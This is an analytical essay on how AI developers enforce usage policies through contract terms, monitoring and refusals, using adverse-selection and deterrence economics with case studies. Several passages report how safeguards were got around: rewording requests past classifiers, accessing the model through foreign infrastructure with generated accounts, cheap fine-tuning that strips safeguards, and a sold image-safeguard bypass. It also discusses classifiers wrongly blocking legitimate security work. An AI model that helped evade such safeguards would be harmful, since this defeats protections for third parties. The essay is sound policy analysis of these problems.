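# Adverse selection in AI usage policies: when technical controls work better than contract terms

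## Three ways to restrict what people do with an AI model

Companies that develop AI models also publish usage policies that restrict what people may do with the models. These policies bind users through the terms of service or, where users download the model, through its licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, read the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different prohibitions, on subjects ranging from spam to weapons.

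Developers enforce these rules in three main ways. A contractual control is the user's promise to follow the rules, together with the consequences of breaking it. Detection means monitoring use so the developer can warn, limit, ban or report an account. A refusal is a technical block at the moment of the request. The choice between these controls matters because they affect different people. A restriction that only honest users obey prevents them from doing useful work without reducing the danger. Economists call the general problem adverse selection, in which a rule or a price drives away the people one would want to keep and leaves the harmful ones, because nobody can tell them apart.

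### One forbidden use, three controls

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, applies to everyone who submits a request to the company's Claude models, directly or through another firm's product. Its hacking clause, for example, prohibits users from writing malware and from searching for or exploiting weaknesses in a system without its owner's authorisation.

Suppose an intruder wants Claude's help to break into a hospital's network. To get an account, he accepted Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract that includes the usage policy, so his request is a breach of contract. But the contract doesn't block the request. It deters him only if he minds breaking his word or expects Anthropic to find and penalize him. The same policy doesn't hinder the hospital's own security tester, because Anthropic exempts work on systems that the tester owns or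 has permission to test.

An account ban works more slowly. Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations and may then throttle, suspend or close the account. The evidence often builds up over many requests, so an intruder may get much of what he wants before he is banned. Anthropic also forbids him to return through a new or borrowed account, but he can break that rule too. In practice, he is held back by the money and effort needed to regain working access. In September 2026 Anthropic cut off several life scientists, as Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One of them had reportedly reached Claude from an unsupported region through US-based virtual infrastructure and an automatically generated account. Monitoring stopped that researcher after the rule on regions had failed to, but the account had already been in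 use by then.

A refusal takes effect before the user gets an answer. Either the model declines because of its training, or a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks whether a request or an answer is harmful, blocks it. An intruder then has to find a wording or method that gets past the block, whether or not he keeps his promises or has money to lose. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, in mid-2026 the company blocked ransomware development and mass data theft by default, with no self-service way to lift the block. It also blocked the exploitation of vulnerabilities by default, but let defenders apply for an exception because such work is dual-use, meaning that it serves a legitimate or harmful purpose depending on who asks and why.

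The hospital's tester, whom the clause left alone, runs into trouble with a classifier because it works on the text of a request. Her letter of authorisation is not in that text, and anyone can type that they have one. The result is a false positive, a legitimate request wrongly blocked. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to pick out interesting patterns in some new configuration options and getting a notice about violative cyber content instead. In the same month, April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers had lost whole working sessions because earlier material in a conversation could trigger a block on even a simple follow-up message. These anecdotes give no error rate, but they show that a classifier can block legitimate work that the contract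 clause, as Anthropic wrote it, allows.

### How the current policies combine them

Anthropic describes all three controls in the opening paragraphs of one document. It adds that running into a block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the policy, which implies that the blocks and the rules do not cover exactly the same uses. To address some of this mismatch, it offers verified access, a programme that relaxes certain blocks for users who prove their identity and their need for access.

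OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, combine the same controls less evenly. They prohibit users from breaching someone else's system. OpenAI monitors use and may withdraw offenders' access, and anyone who thinks it has made a mistake can appeal. The policies refer to refusals only indirectly, by banning users from circumventing "our safeguards".

Some rules in both documents can hardly work except as promises. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain medical, legal and financial recommendations before they reach the individual who might rely on them. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives tailored advice of a kind that needs a licence. That review takes place in a clinic or law office, where no classifier and almost no monitoring can detect it. The length of a list of prohibitions is therefore a poor guide to how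 much a developer can enforce. Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern the user, from model behaviour policies, which govern the model. Training a model to refuse is one way to build the user's rules into the product. Klyman finds that developers have few ways to monitor the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers.

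The mix has also changed over time. Until November 2022, OpenAI made developers register their applications. It then dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring, according to its policy's changelog. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) restores an upfront check for at least one group. It lists an approval requirement for model-access intermediaries, meaning services that let third parties reach its models directly.

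Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this in clauses scattered over several sections, and Anthropic has now gathered them into one. A propaganda office is unlikely to have misread the old version. The clearer text may help a marketing agency that wants to follow the rules, and it gives Anthropic's staff a stronger basis for bans, but it will affect the operators of fake news sites only if Anthropic detects them or Claude refuses their requests.

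### Adverse selection, within one provider and between several

The idea comes from the market for used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its literature.

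In a simple example of Akerlof's model, used cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows what a particular car is worth, so all cars must sell at one price. At $2,000, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay more than $1,500. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw. The average value to the remaining owners falls to $750, and buyers will now pay at most $1,125. Each price cut drives out the best remaining cars, until nobody trades at any price. The market fails because owners know more than buyers. If they knew equally little, all the cars could sell at a price between $1,000 and $1,500.

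Akerlof's example of medical insurance is closer to a usage policy. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out and those who expect to fall ill stay, so the average applicant is sicker. A strict rule can have the same effect as a higher premium. Suppose 1,000 people use a model to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), of whom 990 are authorised testers and 10 are criminals. The developer forbids all exploit writing in its terms but doesn't check whether users comply. If 600 testers stop and all the criminals continue, the developer has prevented no misuse, and the criminals' share of these users has risen from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

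This is adverse selection within one provider, because honest users give up useful work while misusers carry on. Anthropic's exemption for authorised testing avoids the problem on paper, but technical blocks can bring it back if a tester gives up after a false positive while a criminal keeps rewording requests until one gets through. The comparison with used cars fails in one respect. Bad cars ruin the market for buyers and sellers, whereas most of the harm from a break-in falls on outsiders such as the hospital. The developer's business does not collapse, so the developer may be slow to notice the problem.

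Adverse selection also occurs between providers, because misusers gather where the rules are weakest. Klyman counted 69 explicit prohibitions in Anthropic's policy in 2024 and 6 in that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. The number of clauses is only a rough guide to strictness, since all 30 developers also had a general ban on illegal content, but there are real differences between providers. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that where new firms can enter easily, rules that bind only established firms may just move the activity to less scrupulous providers. Displacement is the share of blocked misuse that goes ahead anyway through another provider, a reseller or an open-weight model. A developer that tracks only its own accounts will record displaced misuse as prevented.

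Adverse selection concerns who comes in or stays, while moral hazard concerns how people behave once they are in and someone else bears the consequences, as when a driver with full insurance parks carelessly. Some writers use "moral hazard" for both. A criminal who applies for verified access under a false name is a case of adverse selection, and the remedy is to check identities beforehand. A genuine testing firm that starts probing systems without permission once the blocks are lifted is a case of moral hazard, and the remedy is to monitor what it does afterwards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove who they are and, with some exceptions, requires members to let the company retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

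### When a user goes ahead

Whether a control changes anyone's behaviour depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from the best other use of his time and resources. If the offence brings in Y, and the offender faces a punishment worth s with probability p, his expected utility is p·U(Y − s) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U is the utility he gets from a sum of money. For somebody indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − p·s. Subtract the effort of getting round the control, compare the remainder with the best alternative, and the condition for misusing a model becomes

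**b > c + p·s**

Here b is the user's gain over the best alternative, c is the effort of getting around the control, p is the chance of a sanction, and s is how severe that sanction feels to this user.

Developers can raise s by contract, since a firm that breaches it may owe damages or lose its supplier. Monitoring raises p. A refusal raises c and can also lower b, because an answer obtained by trickery is often vaguer than the one the user wanted. Identity checks raise c, p and s. A false identity takes work to obtain, while a real one makes misuse easier to trace and means the sanction falls on a named person instead of a throwaway account.

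Some invented figures show how much the effect of a restriction depends on the user. Suppose the intruder would gain $500, his effort costs him $50, and he has a 10 per cent chance of a ban that would cost $100 to get round. His expected costs are $60, so he goes ahead. If the developer adds a contract clause with damages of $1 million, the sanction he faces is still $100, because he is judgment-proof: he is anonymous and has no assets that a court could reach. Even perfect monitoring would raise his costs only to $150 if the ban comes after he has his answer. A refusal that takes him 20 hours to defeat, at $30 an hour, adds $600 and stops him or sends him elsewhere. Suppose instead that the user is an employed tester who is tempted to probe a system without permission. She has the same gain, effort and chance of discovery, but could lose a job worth $50,000. Her expected sanction alone is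 $5,000, so a clause and modest monitoring are enough to deter her.

In this simple form, doubling p has the same effect as doubling s. Becker showed that this holds only for people indifferent to risk, and that people who like risk respond more to a rise in p. Drawing on research into criminal deterrence, Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so money spent on monitoring may deter more than heavier penalties. The formula therefore overstates the effect of large penalties that are rarely imposed. But if a new account costs almost nothing, p multiplies a number close to zero, and a developer has to raise the cost of re-entry before more bans will deter anyone.

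Developers can estimate only one term in the inequality, c, by experiment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that has testers attack its safeguards, records the effort needed to evade them, and uses the result in a model of how much such barriers deter misuse.

The inequality does not describe compliant users, who would follow the rule if told of it, whether or not anyone checks. Becker allowed for such people with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. Informing them of a clause is enough to change what they do, as long as it forbids something they might otherwise have done. Klyman argues that most users have no interest in producing prohibited content.

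### What a control is worth

Deterring misuse is only half of the account, because the same control may also fall on legitimate work. The net value of a control is

**M·r·(1 − d)·h − L·f·v**

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the number of attempts at misuse, and r is the share of them that the control stops.
- d is displacement, the share of the stopped attempts that go ahead somewhere else.
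- h is the harm that an average attempt would have done.
- L is the number of legitimate attempts, and f is the share of them that the control wrongly blocks, including work that honest users abandon because a rule forbids it.
- v is the value lost with each of those.

The deterrence condition affects r because a control stops an attempt when it raises c + p·s above b, or when the user tries and fails. Both forms of adverse selection are special cases. If only honest users respond, r is zero and only the loss, L·f·v, remains. If every misuser the control stops finds another provider, d is 1 and again only the loss remains, even if r looks high to the company.

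L is usually far larger than M. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.51 per cent of US conversations concerned elections or voting and about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke the election rules. That is roughly 250 election conversations for each violation, though the ratio is imprecise because the smaller figure rests on a handful of cases and leaves out any violations the analysis failed to recognise. At that ratio, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1 in 100 legitimate conversations will block two or three of them for every attempt at misuse, whether or not it stops the attempt. That may be well worth accepting to guard against a break-in at a hospital, but probably not to guard against a misleading campaign leaflet that someone could write by hand in ten minutes.

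## Sorting users by how they respond to rules, detection and blocks

The share of misuse that a control stops, r in the formula for its net value, is an average over very different people. A bored teenager may give up at the first refusal, while an intelligence service can have ten people spend a month trying to get around the control. Anyone choosing a control should therefore list the groups that might break the rule and estimate each group's response separately.

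Four facts about a user affect the deterrence condition, b > c + p·s. How much he can lose determines the severity of a sanction (s), and whether the developer can identify him affects its probability (p). Skill and patience lower the effort of evasion (c), and alternatives lower the gain from misusing this particular model (b). A user with good alternatives is easy to drive away but likely to continue his misuse elsewhere.

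Eight kinds of user cover most cases. The scores are rough judgements, and a developer with account data should replace them with its own.

| User | What they can lose | Can the developer identify them? | Skill and patience | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | A supplier, reputation, damages | Yes | Varied, with little reason to evade | Other providers, at some cost |
| Careless individual | An account they rely on | Usually | Low | Many, but no wish to look |
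| Professional with dual-use needs | A job, a licence, clients | Yes, given proof | High skill, little spare time | Specialist tools, other models |
| Casual abuser | More than they realise | Often, since few hide | Low | Other easy services |
| Organised criminal | Little that a developer can reach | Rarely | Medium to high | Resellers, stolen accounts, open-weight models |
| State-backed group | Almost nothing | Rarely, and late | High | Open-weight models, sometimes its own |
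| Rival AI developer | Assets and reputation, if traced | Not behind intermediaries | High | Other developers' models |
| Government customer | Little, if the developer needs its business | Yes | High | Other suppliers, legal powers |

The deterrence condition turns these scores into predictions.

| User | Contract term | Account ban | Refusal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Complies | Takes care to avoid one | Stops, and complains if it was a mistake | Large s and a fair p make p·s greater than b |
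| Careless individual | Complies once told | Stops, often in surprise | Stops | b is close to zero |
| Professional with dual-use needs | Complies | Takes care to avoid one | Often stops, even when the work is legitimate | s is large, and c costs scarce time |
| Casual abuser | Ignores it, unless the rule comes as news | Often stops | Mostly stops | b is small, so a small c is enough |
| Organised criminal | Ignores it | Returns if a new account costs less than the profit | Gets round weak blocks, leaves when strong ones cost too much | s is little more than the re-entry cost |
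| State-backed group | Ignores it | Returns | Slows down, and stops only if the block withstands experts | b is large and s is near zero |
| Rival AI developer | Complies under its own name, not through intermediaries | Spreads its requests over more accounts | Carries on, because each request looks ordinary | s is large only if the developer can trace it |
| Government customer | Complies with terms it has negotiated, may demand others | Rarely faces one | Stops, unless the developer supplies a version without the block | The developer can seldom afford to impose s |

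The rival developer wants a model's answers in bulk to train its own, so it is easier to identify by its pattern of use than by any single request. The government customer is different. The model's developer knows exactly who the customer is, and the customer can pay any damages, but a contract term may still be weak because cutting off a large customer would hurt the developer too.

### Penalties that the offender cannot pay

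Contract terms do little against criminals partly because a penalty can't take more than an offender has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this limit for accidents. A person can spend x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cost others L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·L. But someone whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so if he is indifferent to risk he minimises x + p(x)·y and takes too little care, or none at all if his assets are low enough. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would a $30,000 one.

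The same arithmetic applies to deliberate misuse. Suppose a developer's terms set damages at $100,000, and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of identifying and successfully suing an offender. A company with $5 million in assets expects to lose $10,000, a freelancer with $30,000 expects to lose $3,000, and a criminal with no reachable assets expects to lose nothing. If the developer raises the damages to $1 million, the company's expected loss rises to $100,000, but the freelancer's stays at $3,000 and the criminal's at zero. If better detection raised the chance of a successful suit to 50 per cent, the freelancer's expected loss would rise to $15,000, but the criminal's would still be zero.

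A rich offender can get the same protection by staying anonymous, in which case p is close to zero and s hardly matters. An identity check helps against him, but it does much less against someone the developer can name who owns nothing or lives where no court will enforce the judgment. Prison would deter some people who can't pay, but only a state can impose it.

Shavell also found that the form of a rule affects how well it works on people with limited assets. Suppose a small security-testing firm has $30,000 in assets but could do $100,000 of damage. A $4,000 precaution would cut the chance of damage from 15 to 10 per cent. The firm ought to take it, because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. If the firm must pay for any damage it causes (strict liability), the precaution saves it only $1,500, so it won't take it. If the firm must pay only when it has skipped the precaution (negligence),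 taking the precaution removes its expected liability of $4,500, so it will. With assets below about $27,000, it would skip the precaution under either rule. A usage policy that specifies the required steps, such as written authorisation before a test, should therefore influence small firms more than one that only makes them liable for harm.

People with too few assets engage in harmful activities too often, and in later work Shavell (2005) considered minimum asset requirements as a remedy. Selling a sensitive AI capability only to established companies is a similar restriction, and it excludes careful freelancers as well as careless ones.

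### The same taxpayer, with and without a check

Business customers and professionals are expected to comply because they have a lot to lose. A tax experiment in Denmark suggests that compliance also depends a lot on whether anyone can check what people report, not just on their good character.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The researchers could then compare income that employers, banks and other third parties report directly to the authority with income that only the taxpayer reports, such as a sole trader's takings. The authority can check third-party reports against the tax return.

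Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties reported and substantial on income that people reported themselves. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party income, where there was almost nothing left to correct. A third-party report raises p towards 1 before any audit, so cheating stops paying even when the penalty is modest. The authority assigned the audits and letters at random, so any other differences between people with a lot of self-reported income and ordinary employees can't explain why they worked.

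A user's stated reason for needing a model is like self-reported income, because the developer usually has no second record to check it against. If he says he is testing a network, confirmation from the network's owner is more like an employer's report of his income. Based on the Danish evidence, a respectable business that certifies its own purposes deserves less trust than the prediction table indicates, unless the developer can check some of its claims.

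The finding applies best to customers whom the developer can identify. A tax authority knows who its taxpayers are, and they can't switch to a competing authority or return under a new identity. The Danish experiment provides little evidence about how an anonymous user would respond to a warning letter, since that user could open another account.

*Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) argues that random audits can't measure evasion by the very wealthy, because the samples include too few of them and auditors miss sophisticated schemes. "Close to zero" therefore describes ordinary taxpayers with ordinary income, and does not necessarily apply to people with good lawyers and a reason to hide money.

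### Whom a promise moves

If only p and s mattered, an unchecked promise would change nothing. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested this on 21,506 people in the UK and the US, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Participants took one of 21 honesty oaths or none, then played a tax game for real money. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes a version of the game in which players earn income by sorting odd and even numbers, report their earnings, pay 35 per cent tax on the reported amount and keep whatever they hide.

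Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven had no statistically significant effect. So a promise alone does influence some people who would otherwise have cheated, but even the most effective oath had a small effect.

Zickfeld and colleagues looked for characteristics that made participants more or less responsive and found little, so a developer can't use the study to pick out the users for whom a signed promise would be enough. The participants were ordinary people playing for small sums, and probably none were professional criminals. The result supports the predictions for careless individuals and some casual abusers, but it doesn't test the predictions for other groups.

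*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a smaller experiment in which some participants could sign an oath before sending another player a message that might be false. Dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, a difference that narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The oath cut selfish lies, which hurt the other player, by more than half, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. If usage policies work the same way, a professional will more readily keep a promise not to probe a stranger's network than a promise to avoid something he considers harmless.

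### Warnings, arrests and takedowns in the market for paid attacks

The market for denial-of-service attacks includes people who have already decided to break the law, a group rarely found in experiments. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell them for about $10 to $20 a month, so the customer needs almost no skill. Police in several countries have tried warnings, arrests and website seizures against booters, and researchers can count the attacks before and after.

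*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses records of a common type of attack that decoy machines collected over five years, and running totals that booters published on their own websites. The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the upward trend, and looked for drops that matched known events.

| Event | Estimated change in attacks | Duration |
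|---|---|---|
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| Seizure of one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Closure of the booter section of HackForums, a hacking forum, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

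The Mirai figure is less impressive than it looks, because other events disrupted the market at the same time and the effect varied widely between countries. Collier and colleagues concluded that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect. The seizure of Webstresser coincided with a 146 per cent rise in attacks on the Netherlands, which they attribute to revenge against the Dutch police. The two measures that lasted longest raised c for every customer by making it harder to find any working booter. A court sentence changes only what customers think might happen to them.

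The warnings are harder to fit into the table because they affected the growth in attacks more than the existing level. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. The slope of the UK trend in attacks fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign. In the United States, where nobody saw the adverts, the slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Collier and colleagues infer that the campaign kept new users out and did less to change the habits of existing ones. This was one campaign in one country without random assignment, so another British event may have contributed.

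Collier and colleagues doubt that ordinary deterrence explains their results. They say many booter users believed that the attacks were harmless and practically legal, and the adverts contradicted this. If they are right, some people in the "casual abuser" row were compliant users who did not know about the rule. However, the adverts also mentioned legal consequences, so they may have worked by raising the p·s that people expected. In either case, people saw the message while they were looking for an attack to buy. A clause in terms of service they had accepted months before would have been less likely to work.

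When PayPal stopped processing payments for booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. This small increase in c drove away many casual customers, but the service probably stayed profitable.

#### What happened when the police came back

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger operation. Police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, in December 2022 and 13 more domains in May 2023. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may explain only part of the fall. The second wave had no clear effect.

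The difference between the two waves looks like adverse selection. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. All those in the second wave came back, half of them within two days. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the operators who are weakly committed, leaving a more determined group. Visitors followed a similar pattern. The sites that returned after the first wave had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before. The second wave cut that traffic by another 70 per cent, but it recovered in two weeks.

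The fall in traffic would have looked like a success to anyone who didn't also count attacks. Some customers may have moved to new booters or other methods, and a few heavy users can do as much damage as many occasional ones.

Police now appear to sort offenders much as the predictions suggest. In April 2026, 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to booter users, made four arrests and took down 53 domains, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). The customers got warnings, which cost little to send and reach people who may not think of themselves as criminals.

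How much of this applies to AI models depends on the group. Booter customers are a good match for casual abusers but a poor one for state-backed groups. These customers tend to be young and inexperienced, and very few visitors to the seized sites used a proxy or a virtual private network, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. The takedowns also differ from a developer's action against its own users. Police acted from outside against illegal sellers who wanted to keep serving their customers, whereas a developer can stop answering users itself. Its refusals and bans could therefore work better on its own service than the seizures did on booters. The recovery of the booter market is a closer guide to what happens when someone shuts down a reseller of model access.

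### How the sorting goes wrong

The most common mistake is to put everyone with bad intentions into one group called "malicious actors". Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model: 80 casual abusers who would each do $100 of harm, 15 criminals who would each do $10,000, and 5 state-backed operators who would each do $1 million. If refusals stop 90 per cent of the casual abusers, 20 per cent of the criminals and none of the state-backed operators, they stop 75 of the 100 attempts but prevent only $37,200 of about $5.2 million in harm, or 0.7 per cent.

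The remedy is to calculate the benefit separately for each type i and add up the results:

**Σ Mᵢ·rᵢ·(1 − dᵢ)·hᵢ**

The symbols mean the same as in the net-value formula, but each is now measured for one type of user. A single average for all users can overstate a block's value, because the people who are easiest to stop may also do the least damage. It is just as possible to underestimate a block because experts can evade almost any of them. A block can still be useful where casual abusers do most of the harm, as they may with fake nude images or harassment.

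Developers also tend to learn about misusers from the ones they catch. If monitoring catches 40 of the 80 casual abusers, 3 of the 15 criminals and none of the state-backed operators, then 93 per cent of the ban records are for casual abusers. A developer reading those records would conclude that misusers are clumsy and give up easily. Even random audits, like those carried out by Danish tax inspectors, miss sophisticated evasion. Ban records are more biased because they start from accounts that looked suspicious. Outside evidence, such as reports from victims or investigations of attacks, can reveal some of the misusers that monitoring missed.

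Finally, people move between rows. Vu and colleagues note that many booter operators began as customers, and each new generation of attack services has sharply reduced the skill and money an attacker needs. Better tools lower c for everyone, but they make the most difference to people who had the motive and lacked the ability. Someone who once gave up because he couldn't write the code may now need only to describe what he wants. Tools can also affect willingness. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that people may cheat more when they can hand the task to a machine. If a developer scored casual abusers as low-risk when its model could only explain an attack, it needs to score them again once the model can carry one out.

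## Where contract terms change behaviour

Contract terms affect almost exclusively customers who sign under their own names and have something to lose. The terms can influence those customers a good deal, mostly inside their own businesses and long before anyone considers going to court. They can't block a request, and they don't deter a judgment-proof criminal.

### What a clause does to a business

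Suppose a company sells a health app built on Claude. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a qualified person must review any diagnosis or treatment recommendation before a patient receives it, and that person remains responsible for its accuracy. If an unreviewed answer injures a patient, Anthropic can argue that the company broke its promise and should bear the loss. The patient never signed the contract and may still sue Anthropic, so the clause shifts liability between the two firms but doesn't remove it.

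The clause also helps people inside the company who wanted the check anyway. A compliance officer can show the signed obligation to a product team that would rather launch without reviewers. A hospital considering the app can also ask how the company meets that obligation.

Contract terms give Anthropic a right to monitor customers and cut them off. It can suspend an account on suspicion, without first proving a breach to a judge. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a similar right in early 2024. A political action committee backing Dean Phillips for US president had used an OpenAI model to create a "clone" of him that could speak to voters. OpenAI banned the developer's account, citing its usage policies. Because the rule was in writing, the developer could hardly claim that it had no notice of it.

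An invented example shows why firms with assets take such clauses seriously. The health company gives 200,000 recommendations a year, and a nurse's review costs $2, so skipping the reviews would save $400,000. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that an injured patient, a former employee or Anthropic exposes the omission. Exposure would cost the company $6 million in damages, lost hospital contracts and a forced move to another model. The expected loss of $600,000 exceeds the saving, so the company pays for the nurses. A start-up with $200,000 in assets and 50,000 recommendations a year would save $100,000 by skipping the reviews. At the same risk of exposure, its expected loss is at most $20,000, so it skips them. Much of the larger company's $6 million is lost business, so a clause can work on a firm with a reputation even if Anthropic never sues.

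Anonymous consumers have much less at stake. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) point to users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, who made sexualised images of women and children, in some cases by uploading a woman's photograph and asking Grok to undress her. Users had made at least 20,000 such images within about three weeks of 25 December 2025. xAI's terms had clauses on child safety and privacy, and the company had said it would suspend offenders.

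### Duties that only a contract can impose

Model refusals cannot replace a duty to have medical advice reviewed. A treatment plan that a doctor will check can be word for word the same as one that goes straight to a patient, because the review happens after the model has written the plan. A model that refused to write such plans would also withhold them from doctors. Henderson and Lemley report that developers prohibited unsupervised professional advice while their models still answered medical, financial and legal questions.

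Anthropic currently requires human review of AI recommendations in eleven areas, including credit, housing, employment and immigration. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. This exception reduces the burden on compliant users where a mistake is least likely to hurt the person concerned.

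A contract can also require a customer to install a technical control that the developer cannot install itself. When Claude operates machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic requires the customer to enforce limits on speed, force or temperature through the equipment or a separate controller, so that the limits hold whatever the model outputs. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Once installed, the physical limits work even if the operator is careless.

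Contract terms are weaker when the customer reports on its own compliance, as it usually does. A clause that merely requires "qualified review" leaves room for cheating, as self-reported income did for Danish taxpayers. A developer could strengthen the clause by requiring the customer to keep a record of the reviewer's name, licence number and changes. An auditor or a court could later compare that record with the advice the patient received.

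Some clauses protect the developer more than they change users' behaviour. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's service terms said its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Presumably few of them had a clinician check the answers. The clause may help OpenAI in a lawsuit, but it probably changed few of those conversations.

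### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers could enforce most of their terms in an American court. A copyright licence permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so it has little force if the licensor owns no copyright. They argue that developers probably have no copyright in a model's outputs, and that many claim none. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, may also fall outside copyright because they may be purely functional.

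A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that recreate copyright protection. Courts disagree about how far this goes, and in some parts of the United States they won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright leaves free. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, partly because competition law may also invalidate them. Clauses against harmful use have a better but still uncertain chance of being enforced.

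A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a rival can collect them and train on them without having agreed to any terms. The same holds for someone who spreads a fake image that another person generated.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that neither the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nor the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is likely to fill the gap left by contract terms. The first forbids unauthorised access to computers, but a paying customer who breaks a usage rule had permission to log in. The second forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which helps little if the material behind the lock has no copyright.

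They recommend that legislatures, not companies, decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and that developers rely more on technical measures than on doubtful contracts. But they call those measures "extremely brittle". They cite research from 2024 in which researchers spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's customisation service to produce a version of ChatGPT without its safeguards. They add that no filter can recognise a phishing email that looks exactly like a harmless one.

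The two parts of this advice are compatible, because even a technical block that is easy to bypass adds some effort for people no court could reach. The legal argument against these terms matters less for hosted models than for downloaded ones, because a developer that runs the model can stop serving a customer without owning copyright in anything. A business that depends on the model has to consider the risk of losing access, even if a court would not enforce the rest of the contract.

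The record of lawsuits up to 2025 supports Henderson and Lemley, who knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite what they call clear evidence of misuse. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used openly available image models to make fake nude pictures, but the developers whose licences prohibited such images did not sue.

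Microsoft sued over misuse of hosted models in December 2024. It told a federal court in Virginia that ten unnamed people had used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service and had sold others a way around its image safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group had used. Microsoft relied on computer-misuse and anti-circumvention law, among other grounds, which are the statutes that Henderson and Lemley consider weak. But a thief with a stolen key is a much easier target under those laws than a customer who breaks a rule with his own account. Microsoft also hosted the models but did not create them. The case shows that a well-funded company can use the courts to disrupt a service for misusers, but not that a usage policy would hold up against an ordinary subscriber.

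### Licences on models that users download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a customer and has to rely on its licence alone. But many popular models don't come with a usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. Only 106, or 21.2 per cent, had documentation that referred to a usage policy, while 61.4 per cent used permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify the model for almost any purpose.

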